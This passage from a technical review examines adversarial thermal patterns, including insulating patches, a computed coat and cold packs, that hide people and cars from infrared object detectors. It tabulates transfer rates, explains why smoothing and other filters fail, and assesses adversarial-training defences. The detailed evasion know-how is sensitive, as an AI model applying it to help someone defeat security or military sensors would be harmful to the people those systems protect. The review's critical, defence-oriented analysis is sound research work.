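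The result on the virtual car is easier to explain. AIP computes a new pattern for every picture, but Zhu and colleagues adapted it to make a texture for their 3D car, which they tested from all sides and at angles from level to overhead. A patch fitted to one view is in the wrong place, or out of sight, in most of the others. Wei and colleagues had already found that a patch's position matters even on a person seen from one side.

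AIP trailed random shapes by 11 pictures out of 334, a gap that chance could easily produce. It beat them on two of the other six detectors and lost on four. So the re-run gives no sign that AIP's computed shapes work better than random ones on a car that a camera can film from any position. The spline patch did slightly better, beating random shapes on five of the seven detectors.

The low rate in *AdvDyn* is harder to explain because the target was again people. Chen and colleagues confined all the designs to the same region of the body, which greatly limited where AIP could place its patches. They also used a different detector. Their physical trials used a confidence threshold of 0.3, and if this comparison did too, patches that lowered the detector's confidence to just below 0.5 would have counted as failures.

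The comparison in *AdvDyn* probably accounts for much of the drop in effectiveness, because two quite different designs did equally badly in it and are unlikely to share a flaw of the same size. The "QR code" clothing pattern had cut the AP of YOLOv3 to 12.3% in the original digital test, but it left YOLOv5 at 89.9% in *AdvDyn*. With AIP, AP went from 12.1% to 89.8%. The original AP figures may also exaggerate the damage if they leave out low-scoring boxes.

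Groups also have more reason to tune their own design than a competitor's, so the re-runs are poor estimates of the best AIP could do. The 93.6%, however, doesn't reliably show how well AIP would work for someone wearing one patch in front of many cameras. In the physical trial, a single patch did keep working throughout a 20-second film in which the wearer turned by no more than about five degrees.

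### Newer detectors are not immune

Chen and colleagues computed their *AdvDyn* pattern for YOLOv5 and tested it digitally on six other detectors.

| Detector | Success rate | AP without pattern | AP with pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 (target) | 81.2% | 98.7% | 37.8% |
| RetinaNet | 85.8% | 92.1% | 16.4% |
| SSD | 82.0% | 92.3% | 22.0% |
| YOLOv3 variant | 78.6% | 95.4% | 37.2% |
| Faster R-CNN | 59.6% | 93.8% | 14.4% |
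| DETR | 49.5% | 98.3% | 44.9% |
| YOLOv8 | 24.0% | 93.8% | 77.2% |

In the last row, YOLOv8 resisted a pattern made for another detector. Upgrading to YOLOv8 protects an operator only until someone makes a pattern for it. Yong and colleagues computed shapes directly against YOLOv8 and reported high success rates across thresholds. The 2026 coat, computed against YOLOv9, hid its wearers in about 80% of indoor images.

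Designing a pattern to fool several detectors reduces even that protection, as physical trials of the 2026 coat showed. In digital tests, Zhu and colleagues compared a pattern designed to fool YOLOv9 with one designed to fool three detectors (YOLOv9, Faster R-CNN and Deformable DETR). They tested both patterns on nine other detectors, including the six mentioned earlier.

| Detector | Pattern for YOLOv9 | Pattern for three detectors |
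|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8 | 58.4% | 80.3% |
| YOLOv11 | 50.3% | 76.0% |
| Mask R-CNN | 43.4% | 72.6% |
| Cascade R-CNN | 40.1% | 70.4% |
| DETR | 29.8% | 81.0% |
| DINO | 26.3% | 70.5% |

Each detector in this table is closely related to one of the three. For example, Mask R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN extend Faster R-CNN, and DINO builds on Deformable DETR. The improvement is real, but it shows only that three detectors can represent their own families. A detector with an unrelated design might be harder to fool. Like the physical tests, these tests lack a random control for the unseen detectors.

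The transfer results for the cold-pack pattern look stronger than they are. Hu and colleagues report that a pattern computed for DETR hid only 20% of people from DETR, but 90% from Mask R-CNN and 72% from YOLOv3. The pattern computed for YOLOv3 hid fewer people from YOLOv3, at 62%.

The 20% matches 20 people out of 99, and the 90% matches 18 out of 20. The same relation holds for all nine patterns in their comparison, so they seem to have tested each pattern's transfer only on people it had already hidden from its own detector, who are the easiest to hide. The reported 60% transfer from YOLOv3 to Faster R-CNN would then be 59 people out of 98, although the full test had 157. The claim that patterns made for transformers work well against older designs rests on about 20 people.

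### Why filters do so little

The simplest defence is to clean up the picture before the detector processes it. The table shows how often three patterns still succeeded in digital tests, with the undefended rate in the first row.

| Defence | AIP | 2026 coat | Cold packs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6% | 86.4% | 86.2% |
| Fewer shades of grey | Not tested | 82.5% | Not tested |
| Smoothing | 85.6% | 81.9% | Not tested |
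| Total variation | Not tested | 80.2% | Not tested |
| Erasing a random square | Not tested | 79.1% | Not tested |
| Adding random noise | 78.8% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Repainting the patch | Not tested | 76.1–77.7% | 66.1% |
| Random patches in training | Not tested | 77.2% | Not tested |
| Adversarial training | 64.6% | 75.1% | 28.2% |

The car stickers also kept most of their effect, with success rates of 88.8% to 94.8% under five defences, compared with 96.3% without any.

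Smoothing fails because thermal patterns are large and uniform. A common version, the median filter, replaces each pixel with the middle value of the 3 by 3 block around it. Inside a dark patch, all nine pixels are dark, so the pixel doesn't change. A dark pixel on a straight edge has six dark pixels in its block, so it stays dark. Only corner pixels, with four dark pixels out of nine, turn light. A rectangular patch of 20 by 40 pixels therefore loses 4 pixels out of 800.

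A dark square two pixels wide disappears completely, because no block contains more than four of its pixels. On the camera used for the common training pictures, the coat's 6 cm squares are two pixels wide at about 23 metres, well beyond the range at which the coat works. A wider filter would remove larger patches, but one wide enough to remove a head-sized patch would also remove the head.

The other filters fail for similar reasons. Total variation minimisation redraws the picture with as few jumps in brightness as possible, but a plain dark shape already has few. Reducing 256 shades to 64 would change the aerogel and fabric in the earlier example from 135 and 194 to 33 and 48 on the new scale, leaving the contrast almost unchanged. Researchers developed several of these filters to counter faint digital noise spread over an image, and insulating patches don't resemble that noise.

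Adding noise worked better against AIP than smoothing did. Wei and colleagues don't explain why, but patches whose scores end up just below the threshold would be easy to disturb.

Repainting software finds the patch and then fills it in. *Real-world Adversarial Defense against Patch Attacks based on Diffusion Model* (2024) uses an image generator for both steps, but it lowered the coat's success rate by only 10 points. The coat has 36 separate squares, and a program that misses a few, or fills them in badly, still leaves a strange-looking person. The repainting test on cold packs used a "non-blind" method, which normally means that the software already knows where the patch is. The attack still succeeded two thirds of the time, so filling in the patch may be harder than finding it.

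### Training the detector on patched people

Adversarial training adds correctly labelled patterned targets to the training pictures so that the detector learns to find them. It was the most effective defence for each pattern in the table, but its effect varied widely, probably in part because the proportion of patterned pictures differed. Zhu and colleagues used one patterned picture for every nine ordinary ones, while Hu and colleagues used five patterned pictures for every ordinary one.

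Zhu and colleagues kept the proportion low because raising it to 20% or 30% reduced AP on ordinary pictures by more than 10%. Hu and colleagues don't report how their much higher proportion affected ordinary detection. A defence that finds camouflaged people but misses more people without camouflage could do more harm than good in a driver-assistance system.

Strack, Waseda and colleagues (2023), in *Defending Against Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks on Infrared Human Detection*, found a method that needs less computation and avoids that drawback. They pasted random squares into the training pictures, some black, some with inverted shades and some filled with noise. They gave the detector a second category, "patch", so that it learned to label the squares as well as the people. Their test attack was a digital version of a patch made from warming and cooling packs.

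| Training of YOLOv5 | AP, no attack | AP, hot-and-cold patch |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.92 | 0.36 |
| Random patches | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| Random patches and "patch" category | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| Computed patches and "patch" category | 0.94 | 0.74 |

Training on computed patches took five times as long and did no better. With the full defence, AP under the hot-and-cold patch was only slightly below the 0.81 measured under a square of random noise. Strack and colleagues conclude that most of the remaining drop in AP came from covering the body. They also computed 97 AIP patches of varied shapes and sizes and report that the defence held against them.

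A detector with a "patch" category can use the camouflage itself as a clue, because an insulating square on someone's chest is unusual. The category is less useful the more often the detector also applies it to a wet coat or a cold metal bottle.

Zhu and colleagues also trained on random black patches, which lowered their coat's success rate by only 9 points. The two results may conflict less than they seem to, because Strack and colleagues measured AP, which improves as soon as people rank above false boxes, while Zhu and colleagues counted anyone scoring below 0.7 as missed.

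Zhao, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Adversarial Training for Infrared Object Detection via Thermal Radiation Modeling*, use the physics of thermal images instead. The brightness of objects in these images changes with the weather, but the order of their average brightness is often stable, with cars brighter than people, for example. They measure how stable each ordering is across a dataset and weight the detector's training errors according to that stability. On the FLIR street pictures, DINO detectors trained this way were on average 9.0% more robust than those trained with the next-best method.

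The idea suits small insulating patches. If aerogel with a shade of 0.53 covers 12% of a person whose shade is 0.76, the person's average falls only to 0.73, which would rarely change the order. But the attacks in the study include tiny changes to every pixel, which no material could reproduce, so the average gain doesn't predict the gain against insulation or film.

### Patterns that adapt to the defence

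An attacker who obtains the retrained detector can compute a new pattern for it. Hu and colleagues tested this with their cold-pack design. Adversarial training cut the attack's success rate from 86.2% to 28.2%, and recomputing the pattern raised it only to 36.9%. These last two rates correspond to 29 and 38 of 103 people, so the new pattern hid about nine more. This is encouraging for defenders, but the search tried only a few hundred candidate patterns, and a longer search might have found better ones.

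Yong and colleagues ran the closest test for a passive material. They trained detectors for one more pass on images containing the patterns, then computed new Fourier shapes to attack the retrained detectors. YOLOv3 and RetinaNet became clearly more resistant, while Faster R-CNN improved only a little.

The choice of training shapes also mattered. After the group trained YOLOv3 on rectangles, triangles, ellipses, stars and other simple shapes, new Fourier shapes still defeated it, but training on computed Fourier shapes helped. This conflicts with the finding that random squares are enough, though the group's single extra training pass is a weak version of Strack and colleagues' defence, which used 50. Computing new Fourier shapes against the Strack detector would be a good way to settle the matter.

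Zhu and colleagues tested their nine defences against the original coat pattern, without adapting it to them. That should have favoured the defences, yet they reduced the coat's success only slightly, which is a bad sign for these defences.

Defenders have a practical advantage that digital tests leave out. An operator can update a detector overnight, and the wearer may not know. Responding means computing a new pattern and then making it, which takes half an hour for an AIP patch but took about two weeks for the 2022 clothing.

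### Thousands of frames, few independent tests

A standard formula gives an idea of how much the similarity between frames of one video weakens the physical trials. If a video contributes m frames and any two of them have a correlation of ρ, then n frames carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. The main trial of the 2026 coat produced 6,000 images from 100 videos, or 60 per video. About 1,000 of them show the computed coat indoors. With a correlation of 0.3, which is a guess, they are worth about 53 independent images, and the margin of error around an 80% success rate grows from 2.5 to 11 percentage points.

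The 54-point gap between the computed and random coats is easily large enough to remain after this correction, but the three-point difference between indoors and outdoors is not. AIP's 94.7% is even less certain, because it comes from about 200 frames of one 20-second recording.

The coat's hourly success rates over five hours were 83.2%, 82.5%, 82.0%, 80.3%, 78.7% and 77.8%. This small decline may be real, because six readings would be in descending order by chance only once in 720 times.

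The per-frame rate also doesn't measure how often somebody could walk past a camera without setting off an alarm. If the detector missed the wearer in 80% of frames and the frames were independent, it would miss the wearer in ten frames in a row only 11% of the time. Real frames are not independent, so the true figure could be much higher. The groups could calculate it from their existing videos by counting the walks in which the detector never found the wearer.

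None of these papers repeats another group's physical trial with the same pattern, material and detector. When Wei and colleagues compared their physical patch with the 2022 clothing, they took the clothing's results from the earlier paper. Zhu and colleagues made the unified patch for their later fabric-and-foil trial but didn't film it under the conditions its designers used. Repeating the AIP trial would take little effort, since the code is public.

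None of these studies tests a detector from a commercial security system, a car on sale or a military sensor. The researchers trained or adapted the detectors themselves, and most used the same collection of FLIR images from the streets and highways around Santa Barbara. After removing people who appeared small in the images, Hu and colleagues had 1,011 people left for training. Detectors trained on the same images may share weaknesses, so a pattern that fools several of them could still fail against a product trained on a company's own data.

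*AdvDyn*, from China's National University of Defense Technology, claims in its abstract to improve "battlefield survivability", but its evidence comes from YOLOv5, DETR and similar research detectors. A fielded system may be harder to fool if it also tracks movement or combines several sensors, such as the polarisation and near-infrared cameras added in *Multispectral-Polarization-Infrared Multi-Aperture Camouflaged Vehicle Detection*, or easier to fool if it runs an old detector at a high threshold. Volunteers could test this without access to the software by wearing the existing coats, both random and computed, in front of a commercial system while somebody counts the alarms.
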